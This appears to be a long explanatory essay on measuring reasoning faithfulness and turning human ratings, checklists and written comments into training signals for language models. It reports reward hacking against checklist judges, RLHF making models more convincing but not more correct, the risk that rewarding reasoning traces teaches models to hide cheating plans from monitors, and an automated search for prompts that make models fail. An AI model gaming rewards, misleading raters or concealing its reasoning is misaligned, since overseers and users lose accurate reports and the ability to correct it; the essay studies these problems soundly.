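Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. To judge faithfulness, a rater would have to compare the explanation with that process. But raters who understood the process wouldn't need the explanation, and the rest can judge only whether it is convincing. Hiring more raters, or better ones, would therefore only make the measurement of plausibility more precise.

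They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people use a model. A program could highlight random meaningful words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

Someone who understands a model may still need its explanations. A developer might know how it reaches its answers in a few cases, for example because she trained it to follow a particular rule, and use those cases to check its explanations before relying on them elsewhere. A reader can also sometimes tell that a trace is unfaithful. If every step supports leaving in August but the answer is no, something outside the written steps must have affected the answer. But a trace can be unfaithful without contradicting its answer, so reading alone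 can't show that a trace is faithful.

Studies that ask people to rate faithfulness tend to have this problem. In *SpatialChain* (2026), six annotators rated 198 items of reasoning about where objects are in an image, with two annotators per item. Their agreement on what the paper calls reasoning faithfulness was at most 0.49. They checked the reasoning against the image, which is closer to judging source faithfulness, and had no evidence of how the model got its answer.

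*SpatialChain* attributes the low agreement to faithfulness being "intrinsically subjective", and treats agreement between people as the limit for any rater. But how a model produced an answer is a fact about the model, even if nobody can observe it directly. The limit is also statistically wrong. If two equally noisy people's ratings correlate at 0.49, the ratings of someone who knew the true scores would correlate with each person's at √0.49, or 0.70.

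Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. They accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or a one-sided explanation. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. It was calculated after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, so these figures don't measure how well two people agree independently.

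The experts called the reasoning unfaithful for 52% of wrong answers but only 23% of right ones. In another analysis of human labels, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Models may really give less faithful reasoning when they are wrong, but people may also find reasoning less convincing when it leads to a wrong answer. Labels based on reading can't distinguish these two causes.

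### Testing faithfulness by intervention

An intervention test changes the model's input or reasoning trace and checks whether the output changes as the reasoning implies. The developer did this when she changed the tenant's move-in date and wording. Researchers also delete a step from the trace, insert a mistake or cut the trace short, then have the model continue.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested which sentences in a reasoning trace affect later ones. They deleted one sentence, kept everything else and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. The models always produced their most probable continuation, so chance couldn't cause the change.

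One problem asked how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably guess that this depended on an earlier sentence giving the distance. Deleting the earlier sentence made no real difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model write something else.

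The researchers gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions like this, each with four sentences to choose from. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got half of them right. On 25 of the questions, at least half the people chose the same sentence, which is far more agreement than chance would predict, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. People did better on traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on those from Qwen-3 (21%), where they scored below the rate for guessing.

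The deletion test shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but the model may still have used it. The problem itself also states that each sprint is 60 metres, so the model could have taken the number from there once the sentence was deleted. The test also measures how sentences affect one another, and a sentence can change the wording of the next step without affecting the final answer.

Shen and colleagues compared several detection methods with their experts' labels. The table averages the published results over four models and four subjects. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

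| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Deleting steps | 36 |
| Inserting mistakes | 45 |
| LLM judge that reads the whole trace | 62 |

They conclude that LLM judges are the best detectors. But the experts labelled the traces by reading them, as the judges do, so the judges would have an advantage even if both were responding only to plausibility. An expert reader would probably label the tenant's trace faithful, so an intervention test that correctly flagged it as unfaithful would be marked wrong. The results may mean that the intervention tests are poor, that the labels are poor, or both. To find out, researchers would need models whose reasons for an answer they already know.

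### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg make a separate argument against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. Researchers who look for a counterexample will nearly always find one, and a test that nearly every explanation fails can't show which ones are good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs.

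Asking readers to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 would only measure how plausible the reasoning seems to them, so degrees of faithfulness have to come from experiments. For the tenant's question, the developer could make 100 changes to the dates that should each reverse the answer, then count how many do. If 30 do, the model's answers follow the dates about 30% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That figure would apply to questions about notice periods worded like the tenant's. Trusting the model's explanations of anything else would require new tests.

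## What happens when ratings become training rewards?

Training on ratings makes a model produce more of whatever earns a high rating. This usually improves its outputs at first, but the ratings can keep rising after the outputs have started to get worse. In the most closely matched test so far, graded ratings and comparisons worked about equally well for training. Checklists have worked better than plain 1-to-10 scores, but some models trained on checklists have learned to score well by writing long answers that serve the reader badly.

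### How each format becomes a reward

People can't rate the millions of answers a chatbot writes during training, so developers often train a reward model on a smaller set of ratings. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, *r*. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its scores move further from the raters' answers. The right loss depends on the rating format.

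For yes-or-no ratings, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The score is converted into a probability of a yes,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−r),

and each yes adds −log(p) to the loss, while each no adds −log(1 − p). If 60 out of 100 raters say yes, the loss is lowest when p is 0.6. The score therefore predicts how many people would pass an answer. It can't separate a good answer from an excellent one if everybody passes both.

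For graded ratings, developers often use squared error, (r − y)², as the loss, where *r* is the predicted reward and *y* is the rating. If several people rate one answer, the loss is lowest when *r* is their average rating. Squared error therefore treats the steps on the scale as equal.

A cumulative-threshold model drops that assumption. It works like the earlier model of hidden impressions and cutoffs. With cutoffs θ₁ to θ₄ on a five-point scale, the chance of a rating of *k* or lower is

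P(y ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_k − r)).

The probability of a 3 is P(y ≤ 3) − P(y ≤ 2), and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Training fits the cutoffs along with the scores, so the gap before a 5 can be wider than the gap before a 4. The basic version still assumes that all raters share the same cutoffs.

For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

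−log(1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))),

where r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r the score of the rejected one. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. It assumes that one strength per answer is enough to explain everyone's choices.

### When 1 and 5 look the same as 3 and 3

Suppose one rater gives answer A a 1 and another gives it a 5, while both give answer B a 3. Both answers average 3, even though the raters disagree only about A.

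| Training objective | Answer A (1 and 5) | Answer B (3 and 3) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with 4 as the pass mark | 50% yes | 0% yes | A |
| Yes or no, with 3 as the pass mark | 50% yes | 100% yes | B |
| Squared error | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Bradley-Terry | Preferred by one rater | Preferred by the other | Neither |

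In the threshold model, A's best-fitting score is halfway between the lowest and highest cutoffs, and B's is halfway between the middle two. If raters save the 5 for exceptional answers, the highest cutoff is further from the middle two, so A scores higher.

None of these scores can show that A divides people. A developer could instead train the reward model to predict the chance of each of the five ratings, and then subtract a penalty for answers that some people would hate. The penalty seems sensible for advice that a tenant is about to act on, but it would favour bland jokes.

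Researchers sometimes remove answers that raters disagree about before training. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released 21,362 answers with five-point ratings for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each answer. If they differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three closest ratings. They dropped answers whose ratings were still more than two points apart.

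Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data. Clearer guidelines helped, but the researchers and their contractor also excluded about half of the annotations. The final figure therefore doesn't show how closely people agree about helpfulness, and a reward model trained on the data would see few answers like A.

### Graded ratings against comparisons

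In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) directly compared ratings with preferences as training data for reward models. Annotators rated two answers separately, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as better.

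| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" judgement counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly a percentage point, so the best rating model and the best model trained only on comparisons are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the annotations.

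Using both formats worked best, perhaps because comparisons show differences that ratings don't. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since annotators couldn't declare a tie and three people choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time.

The two kinds of data may also have matched so closely because annotators gave both in one sitting. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer-science students rate answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compare the same answers in pairs. Weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, so students agreed no better when comparing. But when each student's ratings were converted into preferences, their kappa with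 that student's direct preferences was only 0.50. A developer who switches format may therefore get equally reliable data but end up rewarding somewhat different answers.

RewardBench also measures only whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. It doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with that reward model will improve.

### What training needs from a reward

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Only differences within the group matter, which suits Bradley-Terry rewards because they have no fixed zero and can't be compared across prompts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Developers who need a pass mark for selecting training data are better off with a reward model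 trained on ratings.

Ties are a bigger problem. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a chatbot's answers pass a yes-or-no helpfulness check 90% of the time. In a group of eight independent answers, all eight will pass 43% of the time, even if some are much better than others.

An LLM judge can reduce ties by reporting how confident it is. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each checklist item as

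D = log P(yes) − log P(no),

using the judge's own probabilities, and averaged the results. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, this put all the answers in a group in the right order 75% of the time on one dataset and 15% on another. Rounding every score to yes or no cut those figures to 31% and 2%. The test is harsh on ties, which count as failures if one answer really meets more items. The "right order" is also just the number of items met, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence scores track overall quality better.

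Confidence scores also change how much each item counts. If the judge is very sure whether an answer cites a clause but unsure whether it explains the risks, the citation item will affect the reward more, even if the designer gave both items equal weight. Fan and colleagues tried rescaling every item to have the same effect, but the share of groups in the right order fell from 75% to 70%. They think this was partly because rescaling magnified the noise in items that the judge could barely assess.

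### Checklists against one overall score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Another language model wrote a separate checklist for each question. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of items met,

R = Σ(w_j × c_j) / Σw_j,

where w_j is an item's weight and c_j is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In another version, the judge read the checklist and then gave the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10.

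The second version did best overall. It achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a 1-to-10 score from a judge with no checklist. The science result is useful because that test didn't use checklist scoring, which could have favoured a model trained with checklists.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from by changing only the information available to the judge, which gave one overall score in every row.

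| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The judge needed guidance on what to look for, and a reference answer supplied much of it without a checklist. The results therefore favour a graded score from a judge with specific guidance, and don't show that yes-or-no answers make better rewards than graded ones. A fixed list of generic items, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than a list written for each question.

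### How models exploit checklists

A model can raise its checklist score without becoming more helpful, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found two causes.

One is a judge that gives credit too easily. The researchers trained some models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and others with a more accurate judge. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the items that the judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part item when the answer met only one part. For example, a judge might credit the item "says to give two months' notice in writing" when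 a reply mentions the two months but not writing.

The other cause is an incomplete checklist. On medical questions, judges with the checklist preferred the model trained with the better judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

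About 90% of the checklist weight was for things an answer should contain. The trained model met more of those items but slightly fewer of the items about what to avoid. A designer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement it should leave out. *Rubrics as Rewards* had found that removing items about pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score. But Mahmoud and colleagues count 76% of HealthBench's weight as being for content that should be present, so HealthBench may be a poor test of whether pitfall items help.

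The way a checklist combines its items can also cause the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model trained on summed medical checklists improved its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer got the important decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

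When a reward is the sum of item scores, easy items can make up for a missing key recommendation. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. Training on that reward therefore favours answers that list many easy items.

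The researchers then grouped the same items and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. In the lease example, a reply that gave the notice period but not how to give notice would earn nothing for that group. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%, while shortening the trained model's answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. A fuller version of the grouping, which added conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8, much better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

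The damage wasn't universal, since two judges without checklists preferred the trained model in nearly every pair on writing tasks. On science tasks, one judge preferred the trained model 99% of the time and the other preferred the untrained one 90% of the time. This disagreement shows that judgements without a checklist aren't a dependable standard either. The judges in both studies were language models, so panels of people still need to check these results.

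### Why optimisation spoils a good rating

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less useful once someone optimises for it. Suppose that before a model is trained on ratings, its replies about leases are more often correct when they cite a clause number, so a rater reasonably favours those that do. After enough training on those ratings, every reply cites a clause number, right or wrong. The rater's standard hasn't changed, but clause numbers no longer help the rater tell good replies from bad ones.

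Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a fixed reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgements, optimised answers against the imitations, and then scored the answers with the original. When they picked the best of many answers, the original's score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

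With reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the starting model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at d = α/β.

These curves show when one model's scores stop tracking another's, which may not be when people would notice a decline. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the same shape in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It also appeared in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak judge, where the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the judge's reward kept rising until about the end.

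People can also approve of answers that are wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension and programming problems under a time limit. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones.

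### Noise averages out, shared bias doesn't

More raters can fix only some of these problems. Suppose a developer has 16 answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest rating. Suppose also that true quality and the error in a single rating both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many standard deviations better than average the chosen answer really is.

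| Raters per answer | Each rater makes separate errors | All raters make the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.25 |

Adding raters to the panel averages out errors they make independently, such as skimming a line, but not errors they share, such as trusting anything with a clause number. The raters in the last column would also agree perfectly, even though half the variation in their ratings is bias.

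The table covers only choosing among 16 existing answers. Reinforcement learning can produce answers with far more of the favoured trait than any of those 16, so a bias can make outputs worse than they were before training.

Random errors can also turn into systematic ones. A reward model trained on a few thousand ratings will learn some chance patterns in them, perhaps that replies mentioning deposits are good, and apply them to every answer it scores. Collecting more ratings reduces these errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists remedies that include averaging several reward models, which also helps if their mistakes differ, but not if they all learned the same bias from the same raters. Another remedy on its list is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each training step, but this can't add a requirement that the designer forgot.

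### Keeping some judgements out of the reward

Developers can detect exploitation only if they have a judgement that the model wasn't trained to satisfy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria provided that judgement, whereas the training score alone would have suggested that the model was improving.

A developer could reserve some raters and criteria for evaluation and compare their judgements with the reward throughout training. If the two diverge, she can stop training early or repair the reward. The reserved judgements should be of a different kind from the training ratings, because more ratings from people with the same bias would rise along with the reward. For the lease chatbot, housing lawyers could check a sample of replies against the leases. Reserved judgements also become less useful with repeated use. If the developer trains 50 versions and keeps the one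 the lawyers like best, she has begun to optimise for the lawyers' biases as well.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the checklist. The gap stopped shrinking at about the time outside judges stopped seeing improvement. A developer can use this measure to tell when a weak judge has stopped being useful, but not to find out what the checklist omits.

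### Should a model's reasoning earn a reward?

Reasoning traces are a special case because developers want to use them as evidence of what a model is doing. A trace may reveal, for example, that the model is planning to cheat. If the reward depends on the trace, training may teach the model to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that automated graders do not see reasoning traces during reinforcement learning.

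OpenAI has also found that it accidentally graded reasoning while training some recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the reasoning traces less useful for monitoring. A review of accidental grading can't establish that rewarding reasoning deliberately, and for longer, would be safe.

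If the reward ignores reasoning, a model gets full marks even when it reaches a correct answer through a mistake, which was common on the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*. Ratings of individual steps would identify the mistake, while a rating of the answer gives every step the same credit. The case for rewarding reasoning is strongest when the answer is hard to check, since the steps may then be the only part that raters can judge reliably. Lightman and colleagues used step labels only to choose among finished solutions, so their result can't show how a model's reasoning changes when it trains on such labels.

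A developer can compromise by rewarding only the explanation that the user sees, not the private trace. The tenant needs to know why clause 9 applies, so it makes sense for raters to judge how well the reply explains it. The separation is imperfect because the same model writes both, and habits learned in one may carry over to the other. Training will also tend to make the visible explanation more convincing, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer, and only an intervention test could check whether it does.

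## How can written feedback improve a model without becoming a score?

Without converting a written comment into a rating, a developer can use it to trace a fault to its source, revise a prompt, produce a better answer to train on, or decide whether a finished model is ready for release. But choosing the version that gets the best comments still optimises for whatever the commenters like, even where their judgement is wrong.

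Suppose a tenant asks whether the email she sent her landlord was valid notice. The model reasons as follows:

1. The lease asks for two months' notice in writing.
2. The tenant emailed her landlord on 1 June.
3. The notice period began on 1 June, because the email was valid notice.
4. The email was therefore valid notice.

Suppose one rater gives a model's reasoning 2 out of 5, and another writes, "The third step assumes what it sets out to prove." The comment identifies the faulty step and what is wrong with it, but not how to fix it.

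### Finding the cause of a fault

To diagnose faults, the developer collects comments on a random sample of outputs, groups the comments that describe the same fault, and looks for what the outputs in each group have in common. She then changes the suspected cause and collects comments on new outputs to see whether fewer comments describe that fault.

Circular reasoning about the email could have several causes, and a rating of 2 wouldn't show which one was responsible. The training data may contain worked answers with circular reasoning. The instructions may require a definite yes or no, which leads the model to invent support when the lease doesn't settle the question. Or the task may be faulty, because the lease doesn't specify whether an email counts as writing and the model has no access to the relevant law.

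The developer also needs to know how common the suspected cause is among all the outputs. Suppose 20 out of 100 comments mention circular steps, and 16 of those 20 concern leases that don't mention email. If only 30% of the leases in the sample don't mention email, missing information is a likely cause. If 80% don't, she would expect 16 out of 20 by chance.

Language models can do some of the reading. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives an AI auditor a set of training examples and asks for a report of at most 200 words. The report names each problematic behaviour, estimates the share of examples that show it, and lists any cues that trigger it. In one report, the main problem was flattery that accepted the user's premise without correcting it. The auditor estimates these shares from its reading, so a developer should check them by counting cases in a random sample. Another model then uses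 the report to score the risk that training on the data will produce misbehaviour. This score is a forecast and isn't used to reward the model being trained.

### Revising a prompt

The comment could also lead the developer to add an instruction to the prompt: "Before treating a notice as valid, cite the clause or law that makes it valid." She would then test the old and new prompts on leases she hadn't used when writing the instruction.

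Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this kind of revision:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool that at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the model's work, a numerical score and written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria.
3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
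4. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, it joins the pool and the program scores it on a separate validation set.
5. The program repeats the process, favouring prompts that lead on the most validation tasks.
6. When the budget runs out, it keeps the prompt with the highest average validation score.

GEPA never changes the model's weights. On six benchmarks, it raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 48.9. GEPA beat GRPO on five of the benchmarks but scored lower on a set of competition maths problems, with 32 to GRPO's 38. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts includes only the attempts GEPA needed to find its best prompt.

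GEPA uses written feedback to propose edits to a prompt, but it uses scores to choose which edits to keep. Most of its attempts were used for validation scoring, and selecting by those scores sometimes made results worse. In one variant, which also merged parts of different prompts, the winning prompt for an instruction-following benchmark scored 28.2 on the final test, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt. The winning prompt must have scored at least as well as the original on the validation set, or the program would have kept the original.

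Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. One prompt it found cut a model's accuracy on 30 maths problems from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the original instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the model then ended most answers with a placeholder instead of a number. Revising text is therefore a powerful way to optimise a model's behaviour without changing its weights, whether the target is good or bad.

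Agrawal and colleagues suggest feeding human graders' explanations into the process, but their benchmark results come from automatic feedback. Those results don't show how much comments like the one about the third step would improve a prompt.

### Correcting an answer for training

To use the comment for training, a developer gives a model the question, the original answer and the comment, and asks for a rewrite. In the example, a good rewrite would replace the third step with "The lease doesn't say whether an email counts as writing, so the tenant should check the law or send a signed letter." The developer checks that the rewrite fixes the fault, then trains the model to give the new answer when given only the question.

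In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried to improve a model's summaries of Reddit posts with written comments. They commented on 100 summaries and had a model rewrite each one 20 times. They used another program to pick the rewrite closest in meaning to each comment, then trained GPT-3 on the chosen rewrites. In 51% of comparisons, with a standard error of 5 points, people preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by Reddit users. Training on the uncorrected summaries gave 44%, so the experiment was too small to establish that the comments helped.

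A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version, described in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired annotators to write 5,000 comments, each about the most important fault in a summary. For each comment, a model wrote five rewrites of the summary, and a language model chose the one most likely to be an improvement. People then compared different kinds of rewrite with the original summaries.

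| Kind of rewrite | Preferred to the original | Fixes the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Written without seeing the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written after seeing the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five written after seeing the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Asking for a rewrite without the comment raised the preference rate from 50% to 59.4%. Including the comment added 4.5 points, and choosing among five rewrites added about as much again, 5.2 points. The chosen rewrites still failed to address the comment's main point 43% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a rewrite has followed the comment.

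The trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. The win rates are lower than in 2022 partly because the human summaries were better.

Comparisons helped more. The researchers generated 64 summaries from the comment-trained model, then used a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons to pick the best one. People preferred that summary to the human one 50.8% of the time. Picking the best of 64 this way also beat every form of training on its own, even when the model writing the summaries hadn't trained on the comments.

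The wording of comments may matter too. With only 100 comments, the 2023 method did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this was partly because their own comments in 2022 often stated what the improved summary should include, while the annotators' comments varied more. If so, it would help to add "check whether the lease accepts notice by email" to the comment about the third step.

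### When the model writes its own critique

*Constitutional AI* (2022), an influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human comments with a chatbot's comments on its own answers. The researchers gave the chatbot a prompt designed to elicit harmful advice, asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and then asked it to rewrite the answer. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. They then trained a model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

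A preference model trained on human comparisons gave each revision a higher score for harmlessness but a lower one for helpfulness than the one before. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did almost as well. The experiment is good evidence for revision but weak evidence for critiques, at least when the model can already recognise the fault. A rater's comment about circular reasoning may help more, because it can point out a fault that the model would have missed.

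The paper's second stage did turn judgements into a reward. An AI compared pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on those comparisons provided the reward. The resulting models were more harmless than those trained only on revisions, but some over-trained ones became too harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Learning from the answer after feedback

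More recent methods train a model to behave as if it had already received feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, read a critique and answer again. They then trained it to give the second answer when it saw only the question.

Song and colleagues still used rewards to decide what the model should learn. They weighted each second answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If one in four first answers is right, the average is 0.25. A correct second answer then has a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely.

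A second method combined ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critique. The table compares both methods with GRPO, which used only rewards.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Training on second answers | Training to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (share correct) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| MATH500 (share correct) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
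| Story writing (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large for puzzles and stories but small for maths. Replacing each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the critic was a language model with about 30 times as many parameters as the model being trained. Some of the gain may come from the critic being more capable, and crowdworkers' comments might not help as much. *MulFeRL* (2026), which also combines reinforcement learning with written feedback, takes its critiques from GPT-4o.

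Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second answer. Their method takes the original answer and recalculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as if the model had seen the feedback first. Training then adjusts the token's probability according to

A = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

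Suppose the word "because" in the third step had a probability of 0.6 before the comment and 0.2 after it. Then A is log(0.2/0.6), about −1.1, and training makes the word less likely there. Words in the first two steps should have values of A near zero, because the comment should barely change their probabilities.

On recent programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It did worse than GRPO with one much smaller model, probably because that model was less able to work out its mistakes from the feedback.

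Comments about particular steps seem especially useful for this kind of training. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used critiques that followed a model's reasoning step by step. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher than with GRPO and 5.3 points higher than when the model learned from a reference solution. Their explanation is that a reference solution words everything differently, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, whereas a critique of one step leaves the others alone. But this training doesn't correct bad comments, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

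### Turning a comment into a reward

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* arranges methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the whole text to a single number. If the whole trace gets one reward, a criticism of the third step might become −1, which would discourage the two sound steps before it as much as the third.

Song and colleagues describe a method that instead converts a comment into separate rewards for different stretches of text. The third step could get −1 and the others 0. These rewards show where the fault is but not what it is, so the model has to learn by trial and error whether the problem is the date, the wording or the logic.

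In one experiment, Hübotter and colleagues averaged their token values into one number per answer, which removed any information about where the fault was. The method still beat GRPO, but by less than when each token had its own values. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the feedback's content and part from applying it in the right place.

### Reviewing a finished model

For a final review, the developer gives the model new leases and recruits raters who haven't seen the earlier comments. She first asks for open comments, because raters told to look for circular reasoning may overlook other faults. The raters can then check specifically for circular reasoning. She should decide which faults would block a release before she reads their responses, so that she isn't tempted to excuse a familiar one.

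If the raters find no circular steps in 100 traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. This assumes that the traces are a random sample and that the raters would notice every case.

The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why a test can be useful for accepting or rejecting a model even if it would be a bad training target. Someone who wants to find a French speaker can offer passers-by a prize for translating a phrase. But if she announces the phrase in advance, people can look it up, and the test no longer identifies French speakers. In the same way, once the model has trained on the comment about the third step, the absence of similar comments is weaker evidence that its reasoning is sound.

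A reserved test can still be too weak to rely on. In the post's example, only 1% of models are aligned, meaning they do what their developers intend, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the rest. Passing then raises the chance that a model is aligned only from 1% to about 2%. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others as reserved tests.

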